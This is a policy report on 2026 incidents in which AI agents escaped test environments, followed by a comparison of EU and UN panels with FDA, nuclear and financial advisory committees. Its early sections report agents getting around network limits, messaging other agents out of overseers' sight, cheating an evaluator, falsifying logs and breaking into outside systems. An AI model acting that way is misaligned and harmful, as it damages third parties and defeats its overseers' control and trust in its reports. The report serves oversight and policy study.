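The activity at OpenAI began in May, while the company was training and testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. By mid-July, agents had got around network restrictions, exchanged messages with other agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate from them, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They had also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to the UN panel's brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

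METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the agents' behaviour. Roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

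The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the models kept running on OpenAI's own computers. The agents had not copied themselves outside the company, so although OpenAI could no longer direct or confine them, it could still stop them by shutting those computers down.

During testing at Anthropic, a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In a statement quoted by Interos, a risk-management software company, Anthropic said that Claude had not copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape. Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model apparently thought the systems were part of the test.

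The cases may need different remedies. A clearer boundary around the test could help a model that mistakes a real company for a practice target. It might not help with OpenAI's agents, which METR found had joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task.

### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face, the victim, reported the intrusion first. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* puts OpenAI's confirmation five days later, on 21 July. The later steps took much longer:

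| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms that its agents were responsible | 0 |
| 2 August | The Commission gains its enforcement powers | 12 |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first general requests for information to developers | 34 |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation | 36 |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief | 62 |
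| 9 October | The EU panel holds a special meeting | 80 |
| 23 November | The EU panel holds its second regular meeting | 125 |
| 4 December | The Commission says that it is assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic | 136 |

OpenAI's first disclosure was also incomplete. The company revealed at a security conference in early August that its agents had spent weeks exploiting its own testing systems before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

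Neither panel can fairly be blamed for missing this, because the evidence was in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's internal records, which neither could see. The EU panel was also only six weeks old when Hugging Face raised the alarm.

But the AI Office should have had an earlier warning. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes free software. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit the incident report that the AI Act required. The report might not have prevented the July attack, since the Commission could not yet enforce the rules and panel members might not have seen it. It would still have given officials a reason to ask OpenAI, weeks before the attack, how it kept its tests away from other people's systems.

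### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises. They planned to stay for two days at the end of July. After they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which brought the total to six days.

METR obtained more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. To read every transcript during their six days on site, each of the three would have needed to read about 70 very long documents a day. Instead, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

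OpenAI's agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. A regulator that asks for a developer's logs will therefore need to check them against other evidence, even if the developer honestly hands over everything.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the arrangement. It allowed METR to print only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

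METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that some of its judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions were affected by the concern that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry about being invited back.

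The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stressed that METR was answering a specific set of questions, not looking for the root cause, and METR has clearly said the same. A full investigation would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would reliably address the cause. That could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

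### The UN panel's brief

The UN panel had no access to OpenAI's records. It worked from the two companies' disclosures, METR's report and wider research. Twenty-six days after METR's report came out, the panel published an unedited advance version of its brief.

The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people have no reliable way to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. Researchers had long warned that this could happen if an agent had a goal that conflicted with human intentions, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) that all three conditions had now occurred together in a real system.

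The panel's most immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. More capable agents may be better at finding loopholes and concealing their actions, so it is unclear whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them.

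The panel did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it separated what the incident had shown from what might follow. It concluded only that stopping these agents does not prove that humans will keep control of more capable ones. The press release was less careful. It drew a broad conclusion from a brief built around one incident, declaring that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

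As in its July report, the panel made no recommendations. It reviewed methods used in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options for governments. It also found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. That is a good argument for an international body, but the UN panel has the same problem, because it sees only what others disclose. Google's disclosure, for example, came three days before the brief.

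Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected to the panel's whole approach. They argued that OpenAI's system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because the company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules. In their view, the panel had presented a company's failure as a technical mystery about its models. They also accused the panel of being opaque and of reading human motives into text that a model produces because it is statistically plausible.

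The warning about motives is fair, because an agent's written reasoning is not reliable evidence of why it acted. But hundreds of agents took part in the attack, and that fact does not depend on how anyone interprets their reasoning. The panel also addressed the company's role, naming poor security as the immediate lesson.

OpenAI can fix the problem with better isolation if poor security was the only cause, but if training also taught the agents to cheat, better isolation will contain them only until they find another way out. The evidence published so far doesn't show how much each contributed, partly because OpenAI kept the earlier training incidents out of METR's investigation.

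Tucker and colleagues would rely much more on making companies pay for the damage. The UN panel had been cautious about this, pointing to the difficulty of proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. EU law has a related weakness. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels quoted by Soares, notes that under the Product Liability Directive manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. A court would then have to decide whether the developer had done enough to prevent the escape, which would require the kind of technical evidence the UN panel was trying to assemble.

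### What the EU panel added

The EU panel held a special meeting on 9 October, more than six weeks after EU officials publicly warned that models were escaping their test environments (OECD, *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, attended. According to the European Commission, the agenda covered the incidents, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

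Virkkunen said the same day that the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). The Commission that the panel was advising had therefore already taken a public position on whether the law was adequate, but not on what had gone wrong at the two companies.

That same day, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

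The European Commission says the panel contributed its questions after the special meeting, so they probably went into a follow-up. Uuk reported in late November that the Commission had asked both companies for more information on every case in which a model had breached containment, on whether the EU was affected, and on what they had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

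These questions cover some of the biggest gaps in METR's investigation, which examined 18 days at one company and left out the planned fixes. If panel members suggested the wider scope, they made a useful contribution. The question about monitoring matches an item on the special meeting's agenda, which makes the panel's influence plausible. But the Commission has not said publicly which questions came from the panel, and its own staff could have thought of most of them.

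When the panel met on 23 November, it was still planning its work on loss of control. It had published no opinion on the incidents and, as far as is publicly known, issued no alert.

An alert would have made little difference, because its main legal effect is to make the AI Office decide whether to act on a danger, and the office was already acting on this one. The EU panel has less excuse for not publishing a scientific opinion, since the UN panel produced one in two months with no special access. The EU panel could have gone further and advised on mitigations, such as whether developers should cut similar tests off from the internet until they had fixed the problem.

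The EU panel was at some disadvantage because its members had started work only in June, three months after the UN panel first met, and their pay depends on requests from the AI Office. But it did not lack expertise, since its members include Bengio, who also sits on the UN panel, and Hjalmar Wijk, one of METR's two investigators at OpenAI.

Wijk has read raw evidence that perhaps no other panel member has seen, so he would know what to ask OpenAI for. But METR relies on OpenAI's cooperation for some of its work, and he may not be free to tell colleagues what OpenAI removed from the report. The Commission could sensibly let him help write the questions and have others judge the answers.

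The people with the best evidence outside the companies had no power to demand more, while the Commission had the power but started with what the companies chose to give it:

| | What it could see | What it concluded in public | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own models, logs and training records | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Changes to its own tests and models |
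| METR | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | Agents had cooperated in an attack outside their task | Nothing |
| UN panel | Public disclosures and research | Stopping the incident does not ensure control of more capable agents | Nothing |
| EU panel | Public evidence and what the AI Office told it | Nothing yet | Nothing directly, but it can ask the Commission to demand documents |
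| Commission | Documents the companies volunteered, then their replies | Nothing yet on the companies' conduct | Information, access to models, mitigations, withdrawal and fines |

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

These powers matter only if the AI Act applies, and lawyers disagree about whether it does, because the Act exempts models still in research and development. Gori told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market. He saw no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model that has never been sold but has interacted with real systems.

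The Commission replies that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. It took the same view when it accepted that OpenAI should have reported the May incident, because OpenAI would have had nothing to report if the Act did not cover testing.

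The Commission's argument is fairly convincing for developers' duties. Developers must notify the Commission of their most advanced models before release, so the law already applies before a model is sold. A risk assessment that ignored the months of training and testing would also miss the period when these incidents happened. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

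The argument is weaker for some of the remedies. Withdrawing a model from the EU market achieves nothing if the model was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could also say it had shut down one model and was now using another. He suggested that regulators clarify which mitigations they can require, possibly including limits on internet access until the developer has solved the safety problem. Regulators could also check whether OpenAI and Anthropic are reassessing risks after serious incidents, as both promised when they signed the Code of Practice.

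The research exemption may apply to some models in an attack and not to others. OpenAI's tests used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly persistent model that OpenAI described as internal. The exemption would be much harder to claim for a model already on the EU market than for one that had never left the company. The Commission therefore needs to find out what each model did, which METR's report does not fully explain.

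### Whether the Commission has been too slow

Other critics accept that the Commission has the powers but complain that it is using them too slowly. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office can already test models, require mitigations and restrict dangerous models on the market, but needs political backing, money and expertise to act immediately. Uuk called the requests for information a necessary but insufficient first step. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by early October even an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had criticised the pace and staffing of enforcement. In November, the civil-society groups behind the open letter on developers' self-declarations urged the EU to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

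The Commission has responded mainly by pointing to the law. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Asked about the proposal, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reported in October that officials were similarly confident, citing the threat of large fines and bans.

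This does not answer the critics, because a regulator can have all the powers it needs and still use them late. Some of the delay was unavoidable, since the Commission had no enforcement powers until 2 August and the companies needed time to reply. But it could have convened its 60 scientists in August, when its own officials were already warning about escaped models, and had their questions ready for the first requests to the two companies. Virkkunen expects such incidents to recur, so how soon experts meet after a break-in will matter again.

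OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the Commission's requests for information, but neither they nor the Commission has published the replies. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, which implies that it had not yet ordered a model evaluation.

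A formal case could end in a large fine, so each company would have a strong incentive to argue in court that the Act does not cover its internal tests. The Commission would also have to show that the company's risk assessment was inadequate. The panel could help most with that by advising whether a competent developer should have foreseen the break-in, given what researchers knew about AI agents before the summer.

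## What expert committees in medicine, nuclear power and finance have achieved

The EU panel is too new for anyone to measure whether the European Commission follows its advice, but three other bodies have long records. Advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vote on whether the agency should approve new drugs. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards examines nuclear reactors for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) looks for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole. All three can only advise. Regulators have usually done what the FDA's committees and the ESRB recommended, but it is harder to tell whether the advice was the reason.

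### Votes on new medicines

The FDA decides when to convene a committee and what to ask it. Most members are outside doctors and scientists, and a typical meeting also includes one representative of patients and one of consumers. The law requires open meetings, which can reveal clinical trial results that would otherwise stay confidential.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings of 18 drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They compared each vote with what the FDA had done by 30 November 2022. The agency's action matched the vote in 262 of 298 cases, or 88 percent. For new drugs, the result depends on how long one waits:

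| Committee's vote | FDA had done the same after one year | FDA had done the same by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

By November 2022, the FDA had approved a third of the drugs that committees had voted against. The median time to approval was 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one, so new evidence may have appeared and the FDA was not necessarily overruling the committees. But it usually did not ask the committee to review any new evidence.

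Much of the overall agreement could also arise by chance, because both the committees and the FDA favoured most drugs. Committees supported 147 of the 207 new drugs in the final comparison, and the FDA approved 162. If the votes and decisions had been unrelated, they would still have agreed about 62 percent of the time. They actually agreed 88 percent of the time, which shows that they are linked but not that the committees influenced the FDA. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advice may persuade the FDA, or that members may predict what the agency was already going to do. The FDA may also set up a committee in a way that favours the answer it wants.

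The best-known disagreement between the FDA and its advisers concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the agency approved after its advisory committee voted almost unanimously against it. The dispute harmed the FDA's reputation. Because the committee had voted in public, people could see that the FDA had gone against its advice and could ask why.

The FDA has also consulted its committees less. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 but 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. According to earlier research that Daval and colleagues cite, the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021. Cost and the pandemic may have contributed. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, cites Daval and colleagues' study as a sign that the FDA, to protect its reputation, avoids reconvening committees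 before controversial reversals. That is a guess, since Daval and colleagues counted meetings and did not investigate motives.

An agency that chooses when to ask for advice can follow nearly all the advice it gets and still make most of its decisions without any. The EU panel is less exposed to this problem because its members can start work on a warning without being asked.

The FDA also fills gaps in expertise by adding temporary members. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that they made up half of the voters at 88 meetings. FDA decisions matched the temporary members' majority at 87.5 percent of meetings and the permanent members' majority at 80.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The EU panel, which may have only a few specialists on a subject such as cyberattacks, could bring in outsiders in the same way.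 The panel would need a say in choosing them, or the Commission could pick people who already shared its views.

Members of the FDA's committees usually explain their votes aloud. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, a study of the cancer committee's transcripts, started from the concern that a yes-or-no vote can hide members' uncertainty. An EU panel alert also ends in a yes-or-no vote, so it would be worth recording members' explanations there too, even if only the AI Office could read them at first.

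### Ties that the FDA's rules miss

The FDA has detailed rules on payments from drug companies to the scientists on its committees. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines a less direct financial link between drug companies and committee members. Many patient and consumer representatives help run advocacy groups, and drug companies fund many of these groups.

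The researchers traced the representatives' affiliations and the groups' donors for 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that took money from a drug company that year. At 11 percent, the donor was the company whose product the committee was reviewing. These figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers counted a group as having no drug-company money if they could not identify its donors.

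The study does not show that the ties changed any votes. One or two representatives on a committee of about 15 can decide only a close vote, though they can also influence the discussion.

The ties were often not disclosed at the meetings. The FDA's declaration form covers such ties in a section headed "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 percent of the form and is easy to overlook. The agency can also let a member take part despite an apparent conflict. It grants such waivers for 27 percent of meetings and has never published them. The EU panel's form has a similar weakness, because it covers many indirect ties only through a general question at the end.

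### How the reactor committee handles secret designs

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards began in 1947 as an expert group advising the US Atomic Energy Commission. Ten years later, Congress required it to review every power reactor application and required its reports to be public (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, 2023, *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*). It has advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission since the 1970s.

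Members serve four-year terms and give the committee about 100 days a year. They need a security clearance and may have to sell shares or give up contracts and grants before they start, according to the Federal Register's *Request for Qualified Candidates for Appointment to the Advisory Committee* (2026). The transcript of the committee's *737th Meeting* (2026) in July lists nine members, who together would supply about 900 working days a year. The EU panel's 60 members would each have to give 15 days a year to match that.

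The committee sees company secrets because a company cannot build a reactor without a licence. The applicant submits its design to the NRC, whose staff write a safety evaluation. The committee examines the novel parts of the case, mostly in subcommittees, which meet about 50 times a year. US law allows the committee to close sessions that deal with trade secrets. The full committee then agrees on a letter to the NRC's commissioners and publishes it.

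In October 2026, NRC staff finished reviewing four gas-cooled reactors that would supply a chemical plant in Texas. Every page of the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) carries a proprietary information marking. The committee had separately reviewed the new features and sent the commissioners its own report on 16 October. Outsiders may be unable to check every figure behind such a report, but they can see what a second group of experts concluded and why.

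The committee also holds closed sessions on the NRC's own plans. For six months in 2026, it met privately with NRC staff to discuss a major revision of the licensing rules. Its public letter of July, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), supported the revision in general but raised detailed objections. Under the draft guidance, applicants would estimate how much radiation a reactor could release in an accident if nothing limited the damage. The committee objected that the guidance did not clearly cover a sudden rise in the nuclear reaction without an emergency shutdown, which in some very small reactors could be much worse than a loss of cooling. It also warned that changing so many rules so quickly could leave contradictions between them. An EU panel opinion on a confidential AI model could be equally specific about a weak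 test without revealing how the model works.

### Whether the NRC listens

The evidence that the committee influences the NRC is weaker than the evidence from the FDA studies. *Self-Assessment of ACRS and ACNW Performance* (Larkins, 2001) lists the committee's letters from 2000, the staff's replies and the outcomes. Larkins was the committee's executive director, so the judgements of success are hardly independent, but one case is easy to verify. NRC staff wanted to stop requiring reactor operators to update their inspection and testing programmes every ten years. The committee objected in two reports and a briefing, and in April 2000 the commissioners kept the requirement.

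Some people who dealt with the committee worried that it got involved too early, while staff were still forming their position, and so lost some of its independence. Others thought early advice was the most useful. The EU panel has the same problem now that members have helped write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, because if they later assess the companies' answers, they will partly be judging their own questions.

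The NRC's commissioners must also reply in writing within 90 days when the committee recommends a new rule, under the NRC's *§ 2.809 Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. They must give reasons if they reject or postpone the idea, and the NRC publishes both the recommendation and the reply. The NRC normally replies in writing outside this procedure too. Four letters from spring and summer 2016 in the NRC's *ACRS 2016 Letter Reports* received answers after 31 to 54 days. By contrast, the AI Office can close an alert from the EU panel without giving a reason.

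### How the committee lost some of its work

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum. His order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, also limits the committee's licensing reviews to issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". On 12 November 2026 the NRC announced a rule to carry this out, which its list of planned rules had described in February as a "Rescission" of the committee's functions. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the change "focuses that expertise where it matters most", and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also welcomed it, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

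The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an investment newsletter that welcomes the change, describes the main effects:

- The committee will no longer automatically review applications to extend a reactor's licence. The NRC expects 85 of these.
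- It will need the commissioners' approval to start general safety reviews of its own.
- It will stop reviewing the NRC's whole safety research programme every three years.
- Its reports will not cover subjects such as physical security and emergency planning outside the plant.

Gayed also counts the duty to reply within 90 days among the additions to the committee's legal role that the rule cuts back.

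There were reasonable arguments for giving the committee a narrower role. Emche and colleagues, writing for a group that promotes advanced reactors, interviewed more than 35 people, including current and former committee members. Most wanted shorter reviews that focused on safety, but still thought the committee could be valuable.

But the NRC expects to save far more time by ending the committee's research reviews than by speeding up licensing. It expects to save 73,100 hours by ending these reviews, in which the committee considered whether the agency was studying the right dangers, compared with 87.5 hours of review for each licence extension, or about 7,400 hours for all 85. Of the committee's work, the research reviews are also the most like identifying unknown risks from AI.

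The NRC can remove duties it gave the committee, but not the reviews of new reactors, which Congress wrote into law. Similarly, the EU panel's rights to issue alerts and ask for documents are in the AI Act, but the two-week deadlines are only in a Commission regulation. A duty to explain why an alert was closed could be added most quickly through the regulation, but it would be harder to remove if it were in the Act.

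### Act or explain in finance

The EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in 2010, after the financial crisis showed that supervisors could check each bank and still miss a danger to all of them. Its General Board includes the heads of the EU's central banks, financial supervisors and the Commission. The ESRB also has an Advisory Scientific Committee, made up of 15 outside experts and the chair of a separate technical committee, which publishes its own reports. The scientific committee's chair and two vice-chairs vote on the General Board, so scientists take part in decisions, though central bankers greatly outnumber them.

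Central banks and supervisors usually give the ESRB data that does not identify individual firms, and it has to justify any request for data on a single bank. This suits its task, because many risks to the financial system show up only in combined data. But *Building on a decade of success* (2024), an ESRB review by a high-level group, still had a chapter on getting the board the information it needs.

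The ESRB issues warnings that identify a danger and recommendations that propose what to do about it. Recommendations can go to the EU as a whole, member states, the Commission or supervisors, but not directly to banks. According to the ESRB's *Recommendations* page, the ESRB decides case by case whether to publish them, partly because publicity can encourage compliance.

The ESRB's recommendations are not binding, but recipients must report what they have done to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB, and justify any failure to act. An ESRB team then grades the responses. If the ESRB finds a justification inadequate, it informs the recipient, the Parliament and the Council.

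Recipients mostly comply. In 2024 the ESRB assessed compliance with its guidance on a reserve of capital that banks build up in good times so that they can keep lending in bad ones. Every authority was fully or largely compliant, according to A&O Shearman's *European Systemic Risk Board Assessment of Implementation of its Recommendation* (2024). This is encouraging but weak evidence that the duty works. Many recipients are central banks whose governors sit on the board, so they helped decide what they would be asked to do. The grades also measure only whether authorities followed the guidance, not whether banks became safer.

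The process is also slow. In December 2021, the ESRB recommended a system for coordinating responses to major cyber incidents. It published its final assessment of compliance with one part in July 2025 (*Compliance report on sub-recommendation A(1)*, 2025) and its assessment of another in June 2026 (*Summary Compliance report*, 2026), four and a half years after the recommendation. For a 2019 recommendation, the ESRB moved the deadline for recipients' reports from the end of 2023 to June 2025, according to its January *Summary Compliance Report* (2026). With a delay of four and a half years, a member of the EU panel could serve two full two-year terms before the panel learned whether anyone had followed its advice.

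### Features worth copying

| | FDA committees | Reactor committee | ESRB | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | FDA staff | Its own director and technical staff within the NRC | Secretariat at the European Central Bank | Secretariat from the Commission, including the AI Office |
| Company information | Trial data that the company submits for approval | Designs that the company submits for a licence | Mostly combined data from supervisors | Documents on request, for up to three members |
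| Response to advice | FDA decides on the drug | Reasoned reply within 90 days to proposals for rules, until the new rule takes effect | Recipient must act or explain | Decision on an alert within two weeks, without reasons |
| What the public sees | Meetings and votes | Letters with reasons | Recommendations that the ESRB chooses to publish | Opinions, with exceptions |

The reactor committee's permanent staff make its heavy workload possible. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page, they prepare members for technical discussions, follow the agency's schedules and deal with applicants. They are also NRC employees, so having its own staff does not make the committee fully independent. Emche and colleagues wanted an executive director senior enough to push back against both the agency's managers and the committee's members. The EU panel's secretariat has no such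 director, and it comes partly from the office the panel advises.

Routine access is harder to copy because it comes from licensing. Drug companies and reactor builders have to supply evidence to get permission, so the regulators' advisers don't need to argue for each document. The EU does not license AI models, but the AI Office could come closer to routine access by regularly showing a few panel members the risk assessments it already receives from developers, if it found a secure way to do so. Those members would then know what to ask for when something looked wrong.

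Requiring regulators to reply to the panel's advice would be much less burdensome. The FDA's record suggests that regulators often agree with their advisers, so the duty would matter mainly when they disagree. Publishing the panel's own reasons would also help, as the reactor committee's July letter shows, because outsiders can judge a specific objection even if they cannot see all the evidence behind it.

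The evidence for these features is suggestive at best. The studies measure agreement, compliance and financial ties, and none compares similar committees with and without a given feature. They also don't measure how many harmful drugs, accidents or banking crises the advice prevented.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Drug regulators and nuclear engineers have had decades to agree on their methods. A clinical trial compares patients who receive a drug with others who do not. The NRC's draft guidance for reactors sorts events by how often they are expected to start. Events expected at least once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation need the most conservative safety analysis, and applicants can generally ignore those expected less than once in a million years. In a country with 100 reactors, an event at the first threshold would happen about once a century.

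Nobody can confidently place an AI break-in on such a scale. Even METR's estimate of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. An FDA committee can vote on whether a trial showed a benefit, but an AI panel may first have to settle whether the test measured anything useful.

AI models also change much faster than drugs or reactors. A drug that the FDA approves 700 days after a negative vote is still the same substance, and reactors run for decades, but new AI models can far surpass the best existing ones within a year. If an EU panel took as long to review a model as regulators take to review a drug, it could end up advising on a model that nobody used any more. The panel therefore needs to give a quick preliminary opinion as well as a full one.

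Medicine, nuclear power and finance have longer records of harm than AI does. Regulators can withdraw a drug after patients report side effects, and nuclear rules on power failures reflect experience with earlier plants. The AI incidents of 2026 supplied some similar evidence, but they were few, and the companies still keep much of the detail private.

The reactor committee faces a milder version of this problem with new kinds of reactor. In its draft guidance, the NRC assumed that any reactor meeting the existing rules would have enough independent layers of protection. The ACRS agreed in its July letter that this was true of the large water-cooled reactors for which the NRC wrote the rules. It was not convinced that the same was true of reactors with new coolants and little operating history, and suggested that these would need separate assessment. The EU panel could take the same approach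 when a developer follows the Code of Practice but builds a model unlike those the Code's drafters had in mind.

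## Which other bodies identify systemic AI risks, and the case for each

Scientific panels are not the only bodies looking for systemic AI risks. Developers have to look for them in their own models, and the EU, Britain and the United States employ officials to test models. Politicians have also proposed putting US government evaluators inside the companies and creating an international board. Five tests are useful for comparing these bodies with the EU panel:

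- access: how much the body can see of a model and the developer's records;
- skill: whether its people can run and interpret difficult tests;
- speed: how soon it can notice a new danger;
- independence: whether anyone with a stake in the answer can influence it;
- power to act: what it can make a developer do.

### What developers must do under the Code

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the Code is voluntary and that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that build the most advanced models accept the duties in the Code's safety and security chapter, which is available on the Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

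Each signatory writes a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. For most risks, the framework divides models into tiers by capability and describes the safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must be above the one the signatory's model has reached. The signatory must finish the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it.

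The company must also carry out a full assessment before release:

1. It identifies the risks, including the four that the Code makes mandatory, and describes how each could lead to harm.
2. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of each harm.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for mistakes.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards or holds the model back, and assesses the risks again.

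The size of the safety margin can decide whether a company must treat a model as having reached the next risk tier. Suppose that tier starts at a 10 percent success rate in attacks on copied hospital networks, and a new model succeeds in 8 percent of attempts. Its real success rate could be higher, because the testers may not have found the best way to instruct it. With a margin of three percentage points, the company would have to treat the model as if it had reached the tier. The chapter requires only an "appropriate" margin, so another company could choose a margin of one point and release a similar model with weaker safeguards.

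The company then sends the AI Office a report that justifies the release in detail and describes the conditions that would invalidate the justification. It must keep monitoring the model afterwards. Before any incident happens, it must also keep records that could help explain one, because they may be lost or overwritten by the time anyone notices a problem. To encourage honesty, the chapter does not treat an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code could meaningfully improve AI safety if enough developers adopted it.

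The chapter also lets the EU panel influence developers without issuing an alert. When signatories list the risks that a model might pose, they must take into account relevant information that the panel publishes or sends to them. If the panel published an opinion on agents that break out of tests, every signatory would have to consider it in its next assessment, even if the AI Office did nothing. A company could still reject the opinion after considering it, but it would be taking the risk that the danger later proved real.

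### Forecasts of more dangerous models

In their frameworks, developers must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher tier than any they have built. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and developers must explain their assumptions. Outsiders would struggle to forecast this as accurately, because the timing depends on a developer's plans for training new models.

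Signatories have discussed combining their estimates into an industry-wide view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The result depends heavily on how the estimates are combined. Suppose three developers put their chances of reaching a dangerous tier within a year at 20, 30 and 40 percent. The average is 30 percent, but hospitals need to be ready for whichever company gets there first. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one company reaching the tier would be 66 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6). Companies use similar methods and chips, so they will tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers this chance. But even if the same breakthroughs decided all three outcomes, it would be 40 percent, so an official who relied on the average would underestimate the risk.

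Each company also defines its own tiers, so the three forecasts may not be comparable. A company could set its next tier so high that it looked years away. The panel could propose common tiers, which would need scientific judgement but no access to confidential information.

### Whether companies' own reports are enough

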